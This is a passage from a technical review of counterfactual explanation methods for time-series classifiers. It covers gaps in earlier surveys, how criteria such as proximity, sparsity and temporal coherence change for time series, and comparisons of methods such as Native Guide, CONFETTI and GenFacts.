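Another possible reason is that much of the counterfactual literature grew out of work on decisions about people. The survey by Karimi and colleagues is about recourse, which suits a refused loan because the applicant can change some of the facts behind the decision.

Recourse applies less well to a heart recording, because a patient cannot decide to raise the 57th value in an electrocardiogram. Treatment might change the whole signal, but it is not a feature in the model's input. A survey about recourse would therefore have less reason to cover methods that alter such recordings.

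However, recourse can involve time series too. Schlegel and Seidl give the example of a patient whose glucose readings would have followed a normal pattern if the patient had walked 1,000 more steps each day. The general surveys also weren't all about recourse. Verma and colleagues included image data, and Guidotti included images and text, although changing pixels doesn't give anyone recourse. An interest in recourse may help explain Karimi and colleagues' choices, but not why other surveys covered images and said so little about time series.

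The idea that the focus on recourse was a cause of the gap is an inference from the surveys' aims and examples, and is not stated in any of these papers.

### Criteria built for separate features

The general criteria assume that each feature of an input has its own meaning, as income does in "Raise your income by $10,000". But if each of the 140 points in a recorded heartbeat counts as a feature, the sparsest counterfactual might change only one point and produce a sudden spike that no doctor would recognise as a different kind of heartbeat.

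Several papers state that this makes time series harder to explain. Schlegel and Seidl point out that a change at one time point may require matching changes at others, whereas people can often change the features in a table independently. Theissler and colleagues warn that a gradient search like the 2017 method may produce series that don't fit the original data, and they regard such series as adversarial examples. According to *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Should be Human-Centered and Temporally Coherent*, even methods designed for time series have mostly kept the distance measures used for tabular data.

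Tabular methods may work badly on time series for these reasons, but the papers don't say that this kept time series out of the surveys, and there are two reasons to doubt it. Features in tables also depend on one another, for example when someone gets older while earning a degree, and the surveys covered tabular data anyway. The 2017 method and MOC can both run on time series, so a reviewer could have included this use and warned about its weaknesses.

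Images present the same problem, since neighbouring pixels depend on one another and mean little individually. Theissler and colleagues suggest two reasons why explainable AI researchers may still have favoured images over time series. Large image collections were available, and most people can judge an explanation of an image. For example, anyone can see that it is sensible for a model to recognise a rooster by its comb, but reading a time series often takes specialist knowledge.

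The second reason is more convincing. Time series also had a large public archive, which Theissler and colleagues credit with inspiring research on classification, but some of its data sets are tiny. One set of heart recordings has only 23 training examples. The difficulty of reading a series is harder to avoid, especially for researchers who want to show readers a few counterfactuals and let them judge the results.

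### Separate research communities

Researchers who work on time series often use a different vocabulary. Many study shapelets, short patterns that help distinguish one class of series from another. Theissler and colleagues found that papers on shapelets differed so much from those on deep learning that a systematic search alone would give an incomplete review.

Someone scanning titles for a general survey could easily have passed over three of the five early methods. The papers on CoMTE and Native Guide have "counterfactual explanations" in the title, but the three from 2020 do not. One refers to "time series tweaking", another to "contrastive explanations" and the third to "explaining any time series classifier". None of these three titles contains a phrase that Verma and colleagues searched for. This doesn't prove that they missed the papers because of the wording, since Google Scholar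 can also match words in the text.

Counterfactual methods for graphs also have their own survey, published by Prado-Romero and colleagues in 2024. Specialised reviews may simply appear once there are enough methods for a particular type of data.

But some researchers, including Guidotti, worked in both areas. Mark Keane co-wrote both the 2020 paper on good counterfactuals in tabular data and the paper on Native Guide. Van Looveren and Klaise, who proposed the prototype method, also helped develop CGM. The two communities were therefore not isolated, and a lack of awareness cannot explain why Guidotti's general survey had so little on time series.

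In that case, it seems more likely that Guidotti left methods designed for time series to a separate review, although neither paper says so. That review, by Theissler and colleagues, reached its journal in August 2022, five months after another journal had accepted the general survey. The surveys whose coverage ended in 2020 probably said little mainly because few such methods existed, and differences in vocabulary would have made those few harder to find.

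### Reviews devoted to time series

Theissler and colleagues describe their 2022 review as the first extensive one on explainable AI for time-series classification. They knew of two earlier overviews, both preprints. Their review covers explanations of every kind, not only counterfactuals. They combined a keyword search on Scopus with a more flexible search of the subfields, then applied inclusion and exclusion criteria. They left out preprints and doctoral theses, and acknowledge that this may have caused them to miss interesting work.

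The review sorts explanations by the part of the series they refer to: individual time points, subsequences (shorter stretches), or the whole series, with a fourth group for everything else. Counterfactuals belong to the whole-series group, and the section on them covers only four papers. LASTS appears elsewhere, among the methods based on shapelets. The review therefore drew attention to counterfactuals for time series but could offer little comparison of them.

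*Benchmarking Counterfactual Interpretability in Deep Learning Models for Time Series Classification* (2024) deals only with counterfactuals but covers just six methods. It divides methods into those that use heuristics and those that use optimisation, and tests the six on 20 univariate and 10 multivariate data sets with three classifiers.

The position paper *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Should be Human-Centered and Temporally Coherent*, from December 2025, includes a table that sorts 21 methods by technique, with categories for distance measures, shapelets, gradients, adversarial learning, evolutionary search, reinforcement learning and causal models. It labels one method, LASTS, "hybrid". The paper uses the table to support its argument that methods which merely flip a prediction are not good enough for recommending treatment or lifestyle changes. It also notes that a person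 may be unable to change one value in a series without changing its neighbours, and that no earlier survey of these methods had considered how this affects their evaluation.

Schlegel and Seidl started from that paper and the 2022 review. They then searched Google Scholar and followed citations from one of the earliest papers on counterfactuals for time series. They don't report how many papers they found or why they rejected any. They sort their 26 methods into six families according to how each one produces a counterfactual:

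- **Optimisation-based** methods minimise a formula, as the 2017 method does.
- **Evolutionary** methods repeatedly alter and combine candidate series.
- **Instance-based** methods use real series from the desired class as a guide.
- **Latent-space** methods change a compressed version of the series and then convert it back.
- **Segment-based** methods change one or more continuous stretches.
- **Hybrid** methods combine several of these approaches.

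They also built a software library, CFTS, which includes 23 of the 26 methods. This meets a need that Theissler and colleagues identified in 2022, when researchers had no common library for comparing explanations of time-series classifiers.

A 2026 review by Li et al. covers only univariate classification. It groups methods by their underlying principles and tests them on a range of data sets. None of the methods achieved validity, proximity, sparsity and plausibility at once, which matches what Guidotti found for general methods.

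### How far the reviews agree

Of the 21 methods in *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Should be Human-Centered and Temporally Coherent*, 19 also appear in Schlegel and Seidl's table. Schlegel and Seidl used the earlier paper as a starting point, so the overlap doesn't show that the reviews have found nearly everything. Both could be missing the same work.

The reviews agree less on how to classify the methods:

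| Method | Theissler and colleagues | *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Should be Human-Centered and Temporally Coherent* | Schlegel and Seidl |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASTS | Subsequences (shapelets) | Hybrid | Latent space |
| CoMTE | Whole series | Distance | Optimisation |
| Native Guide | Whole series | Distance | Instance-based |
| CELS | Not included | Gradients | Instance-based |
| SPARCE | Not included | Adversarial learning | Hybrid |

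LASTS shows how such differences arise. It compresses a series with an autoencoder, generates similar examples with a genetic algorithm, and explains the prediction with a decision tree based on shapelets. The label "latent space" describes the first step, "shapelets" describes the last, and "hybrid" covers the combination. All three labels are reasonable, but anyone comparing families of methods across the reviews would be comparing different groups.

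The position paper lists Glacier for univariate series only, whereas Schlegel and Seidl list it for both univariate and multivariate series. A hospital with recordings from several sensors would need to check the original Glacier paper or the code before choosing it.

The tables also go out of date quickly. The newest methods in Schlegel and Seidl's table are from 2024, although their survey appeared in March 2026. That same month, *Counterfactual eXplainable AI (XAI) Method for Deep Learning-Based Multivariate Time Series Classification* (Cetina, Benguessoum and colleagues, 2026) introduced CONFETTI, a method for multivariate series. *Counterfactual Explanations via Latent Structure for Time Series Classification* (Yamaguchi, Kaji and colleagues, 2026) introduced CELT. CELT also works with one-class models, which recognise a single class, such as normal operation, instead of choosing among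 several.

### Forecasting and other gaps

All of these reviews are about classification. *Counterfactual Explanation for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting with Exogenous Variables* (Kinjo, 2025) divides research on counterfactuals for time series into three main areas: classification, anomaly detection and forecasting. Anomaly detection is closely related to classification, since the aim is to change a series until the model no longer flags it as abnormal. Forecasting differs more, because the model predicts future values rather than a class, so the user must specify which values would count as a better forecast.

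Kinjo found few studies of forecasting. One, from 2023, introduced ForecastCF, which changes a univariate series until the forecast stays between an upper and a lower limit. Its developers left multivariate series and outside influences to later work. Kinjo's method changes outside influences, such as advertising, to bring predicted sales closer to a target over several time steps. The user can exclude influences that nobody controls, such as the weather.

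Forecasting of this kind is closer to Alice's loan than to the heartbeat, because a company can decide to spend more on advertising, just as an applicant may be able to reduce her debts. The lack of research on such forecasting therefore can't be due to an interest in recourse, which should have made forecasting one of the more attractive uses of time series. Schlegel and Seidl leave forecasting to future research, and note that a change at one time may affect the model's predictions at several later times.

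Evidence from users is also scarce. Theissler and colleagues found user studies in few of the papers they reviewed, and in none of the papers on subsequences. Four years later, Schlegel and Seidl reported that most research on counterfactuals for time series still concerned algorithms rather than the people who would use them.

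## How the criteria change for time series

The usual formulas for proximity and sparsity ignore the order of the time points, so shuffling a series and its counterfactual in the same way would not change the scores. The scores therefore don't indicate whether the changed points are next to each other or whether the new series still has a realistic shape. Researchers have redefined most of the criteria for time series and added one, temporal coherence.

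### Three edits with the same distance

Suppose a series has 100 points and three methods each propose an edit. Edit A raises four neighbouring points by 1. Edit B alternately adds and subtracts 0.2 along the whole series. Edit C raises four points that are far apart by 1.

| Measure | Edit A | Edit B | Edit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 distance | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| L1 distance | 4 | 20 | 4 |
| L0 (points changed) | 4 | 100 | 4 |
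| L∞ (largest single change) | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Changed segments | 1 | 1 | 4 |

All three edits have an L2 distance of 2, because the squared changes add up to 4. L0, L1 and L∞ each separate B from the other two, but only the number of changed segments separates A from C. That number can't separate A from B, because B changes every point and so also counts as one segment. Yet the edits would look very different on a plot, with A as a single raised stretch, B resembling electrical noise, and C resembling four faults in the recording. Schlegel and Seidl call this problem a "temporal blind spot" in metrics borrowed from tabular data.

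L2 distance also handles changes in timing poorly. Suppose a series is flat except for one point that is 1 unit higher. If the counterfactual moves this spike two steps later, two points differ by 1, so the L2 distance is √2, or about 1.41. The distance would be the same if the spike moved 50 steps, and only 1 if the spike disappeared.

Dynamic time warping (DTW) allows for such shifts by stretching parts of the series. It pairs every point in one series with one or more points in the other, keeps the points in order, and picks the pairing with the smallest total difference. In this example, it pairs the two spikes with each other and flat points with flat points, so the distance is 0.

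DTW can also ignore differences in timing that matter. The distance is still 0 if the spike moves 50 steps, unless researchers limit how far apart two paired points can be. In a heart recording, the delay between two waves may be what matters. DTW does not solve the first problem either. If the original series is flat, and DTW squares the differences and takes the root of their sum, A, B and C all score 2 again.

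### New definitions

| Criterion | Tabular data | Time series |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | The model makes the desired prediction | The same |
| Proximity | The values change little | The shape changes little, even if its timing shifts slightly |
| Sparsity | Few features change | Few, short segments change, or few channels |
| Plausibility | The combination of values resembles real cases | The levels, shape and rhythm resemble real series of the desired class |
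| Actionability | The person can change these features | Someone can still influence these values |
| Temporal coherence | Causal relations between features are the closest equivalent | Later values still fit the earlier ones |

In *Instance-based Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Classification* (2020), Delaney, Greene and Keane consider the limit of two changed features unsuitable for long recordings. They argue that a good counterfactual should instead change one continuous segment that helps distinguish the classes.

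Very small changes make it harder to count changed segments or points. *Benchmarking Counterfactual Interpretability in Deep Learning Models for Time Series Classification* gives an example from GunPoint, a data set that tracks a person's hand as they draw a gun or point a finger. The 2017 method changed every point in one series, but only two changes were visible on a plot. The benchmark therefore counts only changes of at least 0.25% of the original series' range, which reduces the share of changed points from 100% to about 1%. It also treats a changed segment as continuous even if a very short part of it matches the original.

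Ignoring small changes is risky because the prediction may depend on them. If the series in the first example had a range of 100 units, the threshold would be 0.25 and edit B would count as no change. The benchmark therefore adds a sensitivity test, which undoes every change below the threshold and runs the model again. If the prediction is different, the visible changes alone don't explain the result, and a plot would mislead the user.

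Counting segments doesn't suit every data set. In the Earthquake data, the series consist of isolated peaks separated by zeros, so changing single points may be reasonable. With multivariate series, the number of changed channels can matter more. Suppose a machine has three sensors that each record 207 values. Replacing all of one sensor's values changes a third of the data, while replacing 20 time steps from all three sensors changes only about 10%. An engineer looking for a faulty part might still learn more from the counterfactual that changes one sensor.

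### Realistic shapes and later effects

Schlegel and Seidl's library can check plausibility by measuring whether a counterfactual preserves the series' autocorrelation and frequency content. Autocorrelation measures how strongly values correlate with earlier ones. Suppose the 100 points form a smooth wave that completes two cycles between −1 and 1. The correlation between each value and the next is about 0.99. Edit A lowers it to about 0.97, B to about 0.85 and C to about 0.92, so this measure distinguishes all three edits.

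Frequency content is how much of a series' variation comes from slow rhythms and how much from fast ones. Edit B adds the fastest rhythm that a series of 100 points can contain. This rhythm was absent from the original wave and accounts for about 7% of the variation in the new series.

However, a good counterfactual sometimes has to change the rhythm. If a model classifies a heartbeat as too fast, the counterfactual needs a slower rhythm, which a method that preserves the original frequencies exactly cannot produce. Counterfactuals should therefore be compared with real series of the desired class, as Schlegel and Seidl recommend for plausibility in general. They note that few methods explicitly preserve long-term patterns such as trends and seasons.

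Temporal coherence requires more than realistic parts. Suppose a method copies a segment with values around 5 into a series with values around 2. Every value comes from a real recording, but the new series jumps by about 3 at both ends of the segment. In multivariate data, one channel may also affect another after a delay. If a patient's blood pressure normally falls 20 minutes after a dose of medicine, a counterfactual that removes the dose should also remove the later fall. If the method left the fall in place, each channel could still look realistic on its own.

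Coherence has no standard score. Schlegel and Seidl mention measures of whether an edit disrupts the order of events, but say that the lack of common metrics for temporal plausibility makes papers hard to compare.

Actionability changes for time series because the recorded values are in the past. Suppose a model classifies a patient from the last 30 days of glucose readings, and a counterfactual lowers the readings from days 5 to 8. This may explain the prediction, but the patient can't change those readings. Ten days later, the model's input will contain 20 of the old readings and ten new ones. A method that gives advice for that date should keep the 20 old readings fixed and change only the ten new ones.

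Even future readings, like a credit score, change only as a result of something else, such as diet or exercise. Schlegel and Seidl therefore want each change to correspond to a real intervention of reasonable size, and note that current methods rarely include a user's own constraints.

### Native Guide step by step

Native Guide, the method by Delaney and colleagues, edits a series by copying part of a real one:

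1. It finds the most similar training series that belongs to another class, called the nearest unlike neighbour.
2. It gives each time point a weight for its influence on the prediction. For some neural networks, a technique called class activation mapping supplies these weights.
3. It finds the short segment with the most influence and copies the neighbour's values for that segment into the original series.
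4. It runs the model on the result. If the class hasn't changed, it tries a longer segment and repeats the test.

For example, suppose a series consists of ten zeros, and a model labels a series "abnormal" if its values add up to more than 4. The nearest abnormal series is 1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0, 1, 1. The method copies the 3 first because it has the most influence, but the total is then only 3. It then copies the 3 and an adjacent 2, which brings the total to 5 and changes the prediction. The counterfactual differs from the original at two points, while the series it copied from differs at eight.

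In the worst case, the segment grows until it covers the whole series and the method returns the neighbour itself. A user can get several different counterfactuals by repeating the process with the next-nearest neighbours.

Delaney and colleagues compared Native Guide with the 2017 method on five data sets. (They also tried DiCE, but it did not produce diverse counterfactuals in a reasonable time.) Both methods' counterfactuals were closer to the original than the nearest unlike neighbour was in L1 and L2 distance, but the 2017 method's were farther away in L∞ distance, apparently because they contained sudden spikes.

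They then checked plausibility with four outlier tests on each of five data sets, which made 20 comparisons. Native Guide had fewer outliers in 18, tied in one and had more in one. The table shows the results for ECG200, a set of heart recordings.

| Outlier test | 2017 method: share of outliers | Native Guide: share of outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 28% | 26% |
| Local outlier factor | 22% | 2% |
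| One-class support vector machine (SVM) | 50% | 16% |
| The same SVM, applied to a profile of repeated patterns | 44% | 13% |

Native Guide's advantage is very small by the first test and large by the others, so a paper that reported only one test could mislead readers. Delaney and colleagues write that starting from a real series guarantees plausibility, but this holds only until the method mixes that series with another. On one data set, the one-class SVM classified half of Native Guide's counterfactuals as outliers.

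### What other families favour

Gradient methods such as the 2017 one favour proximity but may spread small changes across the whole series, as in edit B. Developers can add other goals to the formula. *Towards plausibility in time series counterfactual explanations* (Kostrzewa, Galus and Zięba, 2026) adds a term that uses a smooth version of DTW to pull the counterfactual towards several real series of the desired class.

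Evolutionary methods can favour sparsity and diversity. Sub-SpaCE, for example, allows changes only in a few continuous segments. Evolutionary methods are slow because they need many runs of the model. Latent-space methods favour plausibility. Their counterfactuals tend to have a realistic overall shape, but a small change to the compressed series can alter many time points.

Schlegel and Seidl rate six families of methods, including these:

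| Family | Temporal coherence | Sparsity | Realism | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation, including gradient methods | Low to medium | Low | Low to medium | Low |
| Evolutionary | High | High | Medium to high | High |
| Instance-based, including Native Guide | High | Medium to high | High | Medium |
| Latent-space | High | Medium | High | Medium to high |
| Segment-based | Very high | High | High | Medium |
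| Hybrid | High | High | High | Medium to high |

Schlegel and Seidl rated the six families qualitatively, using published results and their own understanding of the methods. They did not test all six in one experiment, and methods within a family can differ widely.

In Schlegel and Seidl's own tests, evolutionary methods changed as little as 10% of a series, while unconstrained optimisation could change over 70% of the points by very small amounts. These figures are examples of what the methods can do, not averages.

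A series from FordA, a set of recordings from car sensors, illustrates the choice between explanations. A gradient method might lower the whole series slightly, while Native Guide might replace one oscillation around time point 100. An evolutionary method might offer two options, changing either the same oscillation or a dip around point 250. If an engineer knows what happened in the engine at point 100, Native Guide's explanation is probably the most useful, even if its L2 distance is larger.

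### A benchmark of six methods

*Benchmarking Counterfactual Interpretability in Deep Learning Models for Time Series Classification* compared six methods, including a baseline that returned the nearest unlike neighbour unchanged.

| Method | Did well on | Did badly on |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged neighbour | Validity, plausibility, number of segments, speed | L1 and L2 on univariate data |
| Native Guide (univariate only) | Validity, L1 and L2, plausibility, number of segments, speed | No major weakness in the scores, but it needs access to the model's internals |
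| CoMTE, which replaces whole channels (multivariate only) | Validity, plausibility, number of segments | L1 and L2 |
| SETS, which swaps shapelets | Sensitivity to tiny changes | Validity |
| 2017 method | L1 and L2, number of visibly changed points | Validity, number of segments, sensitivity to tiny changes |
| TSEvo, an evolutionary method | Validity, number of visibly changed points | Plausibility, number of segments, speed |

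No method did best on everything. The baseline, an unchanged neighbour, was the most plausible because it is a real series, but it doesn't show which part of the series matters. A high plausibility score therefore means little unless the counterfactual is also closer or sparser than this baseline. Native Guide met that standard on univariate data with two of the benchmark's three neural networks. It couldn't run on the third, which doesn't support class activation mapping.

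On the third network, the unchanged neighbour had the best L∞ score because the other methods had introduced jumps larger than any difference between the original and the neighbour, which is a completely different series. Validity and plausibility also varied between networks, while L1, L2 and sparsity were more consistent.

The multivariate results need more caution. The researchers started with 13 data sets but dropped three because some methods ran out of time. They also left the 2017 method out of this comparison because it ran out of time on six of the 13. These choices made the remaining comparisons fairer, but the rankings do not show how often a slow method would fail in practice. SETS scored well on proximity, but the researchers suspect this was because it found few valid counterfactuals and could make only limited changes.

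In their 2026 review, Li et al. likewise found no method that met all the main criteria, and newer methods are mostly designed to balance the criteria better.

### Methods from 2026

CONFETTI, by Cetina and colleagues, extends the idea behind Native Guide to several channels. It finds a neighbour that the model classifies with enough confidence and copies an influential segment from all the channels at once. An evolutionary search then selects which values in that segment to keep from the neighbour and which to restore. The search optimises for high confidence, few changed values and a short distance.

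Cetina and colleagues tested CONFETTI on seven data sets with two neural networks. The table shows averages for one of the networks, with CONFETTI set to favour sparsity.

| Method | Validity | Values left unchanged | L1 distance | Run time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONFETTI | 100% | 88% | 100 | 204 |
| CoMTE | 93% | 54% | 284 | 341 |
| SETS | 77% | 2% | 924 | 84 |
| TSEvo | 80% | 1% | 955 | 8,625 |

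CONFETTI did best on three of these measures, although SETS was faster. But CONFETTI's counterfactuals were close to the decision boundary, with an average predicted probability of 41% for the original class. A stricter setting reduced this to 3% and lowered the share of unchanged values only from 88% to 81%, which seems worthwhile for most users.

The sparsity score shares L0's weakness. It counts unchanged values but not segments, so edits A and C would both score 96%. CONFETTI's search can restore individual values within the copied segment, which could leave several separate changes. Counting segments would show whether its counterfactuals are as easy to read as one would expect from the 88%.

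CELT, by Yamaguchi and colleagues, directly minimizes the number of segments it changes. It first learns a compressed representation in which series of the desired class form clusters and other series lie farther away, then uses this structure to choose which segments to edit. CELT thus combines the plausibility of latent-space methods with a better definition of sparsity for time series.

Most of these methods start a new search for each series. *Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning* (Li, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a network once to propose counterfactuals. The network edits the series in an autoencoder's compressed form. During training, it gets a reward of 1 if the model puts the result in the desired class and 0 otherwise. A second network learns to predict this reward, which gives the first a smooth signal to learn from. A penalty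 on L1 and L2 keeps the changes small.

Across 13 univariate data sets, an average of 95% of the new method's counterfactuals were valid. The validity rates of two older methods, TimeX and Info-CELS, were often close to 100% but fell below 70% on some data sets. The new method's counterfactuals had low outlier scores on all three tests, but their L1 and L2 distances were larger than those of methods that edit the series directly. This is the usual pattern for latent-space methods. Plots of the GunPoint data still showed some small distortions, which Li and colleagues attribute partly to the autoencoder.

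The time saved depends on how many series need an explanation. If training took ten minutes and an older method needed five seconds per series, the trained network would take less total time after about 120 series. In the tests, the older methods were faster on small data sets such as Coffee, which has 28 test series. The trained network had the lowest total time on the largest data sets, including one with 2,850.

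### Conflicting results and shared software

Tests of the same method can give very different results:

| Method and measure | One test | Another test |
|---|---|---|
| TSEvo: validity | Always valid, in the 2024 benchmark | About 80%, in Cetina and colleagues |
| CoMTE and TSEvo: L1 on multivariate data | TSEvo closer, in the 2024 benchmark | CoMTE closer, in Cetina and colleagues |
| 2017 method: L∞ | Larger than for the unchanged neighbour, in Delaney and colleagues | Smaller than for the policy-learning method, in Li and colleagues |
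| Glacier: validity | Similar to the best competitor, in Wang et al. | Zero on some data sets, in Li and colleagues |

The last row concerns a method from *Glacier*, in which Wang et al. (2024) tested several versions of it on 40 data sets. Li and colleagues used one version, which edits a compressed form of the series, so both results may be correct.

Settings could explain some of the other differences. Cetina and colleagues limited TSEvo to 100 rounds of evolution. Delaney and colleagues ran the 2017 method with a gradient-free search, which may have contributed to its spikes. In the third row, the method is also compared with two different alternatives, so the results don't prove a contradiction. The first two rows are harder to reconcile, and they also cast doubt on the high sparsity rating for evolutionary methods. TSEvo left only 1% of values unchanged in one test, although it did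 well on visible changes in the other.

Shared software could make such differences easier to investigate. CFTS, the library by Schlegel and Seidl, calculates the usual distances, DTW, the number and length of changed segments, and how well a counterfactual preserves autocorrelation and frequencies. It also measures diversity and stability. TSCFEval, another library from 2026, has 11 metrics in six groups. It can select test cases by the model's confidence, so that a benchmark doesn't consist only of easy cases near the decision boundary.

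TSCFEval can also combine its metrics into one weighted score, with the usual drawback that someone has to choose the weights.

### A test with gestures

*GenFacts* (Seifi, Ibrahimi and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that closeness can be a poor guide to usefulness. The study used a radar sensor that recognises hand gestures, such as a swipe to the right. A user can't change a gesture after making it but can repeat it correctly, so a counterfactual could work as practical advice.

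GenFacts searches a latent space, starting from the average of several real examples of the desired gesture. The GenFacts paper argues that sparse changes are often unrealistic for time series with several channels because the channels depend on one another. For example, if a hand moves 10 cm closer in a tenth of a second, its speed has to average 1 metre per second, so changing the distance without the speed would describe an impossible movement.

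Seifi and colleagues first measured plausibility with outlier tests and distances from the training data. They then recorded diagonal swipes, which fall between the gestures the model recognizes. Five evaluators judged whether each counterfactual clearly corrected the movement and showed the user what to do differently.

| Method | L1 distance | Plausible | Judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
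| Van Looveren and Klaise's prototype method | 1.8 | 0% | 2.1% |
| Multi-SpaCE, an evolutionary method | 28.8 | 71.9% | 5.5% |
| TSEvo | 50.6 | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| CoMTE | 63.4 | 68.8% | 38.6% |
| GenFacts | 97.5 | 87.5% | 90.4% |
| SPARCE, a method for sparse changes | 450.6 | 0% | 9.7% |

The prototype method, which was not designed for time series, made by far the smallest changes, but only about half of its counterfactuals were valid and almost none helped the human evaluators. GenFacts made larger changes than four of the other five methods and still did much better with the evaluators.

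Plausibility was not enough to judge interpretability either. Multi-SpaCE and CoMTE had similar plausibility scores, but the evaluators found CoMTE's counterfactuals interpretable seven times as often. The plausibility test summarised each series by features such as its averages and correlations, so it could miss broken or jerky movements that a person would notice. The abstract reports an improvement in plausibility of 18.7 percentage points, which is the gap to CoMTE. The gap to Multi-SpaCE, the closest competitor, was 15.6 points.

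The test had only five evaluators and one type of ambiguous gesture, so it can't show that GenFacts would work as well for heart recordings or machine sensors. It's obvious how to correct a diagonal swipe, but even a specialist may not know what a changed sensor signal means. The evaluators also judged the advice without having to follow it. A more direct test would be to have people repeat the gesture after seeing the counterfactual and measure how often the model then recognised it.

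Another way to test understanding is to let people experiment. Håvardstun, Ferri and colleagues (2024) built a tool and evaluated it with users. It shows them typical series and counterfactuals, then lets them create their own series and see how the model classifies them. Users can form a theory about the model and test it, for example by moving or shrinking a peak.
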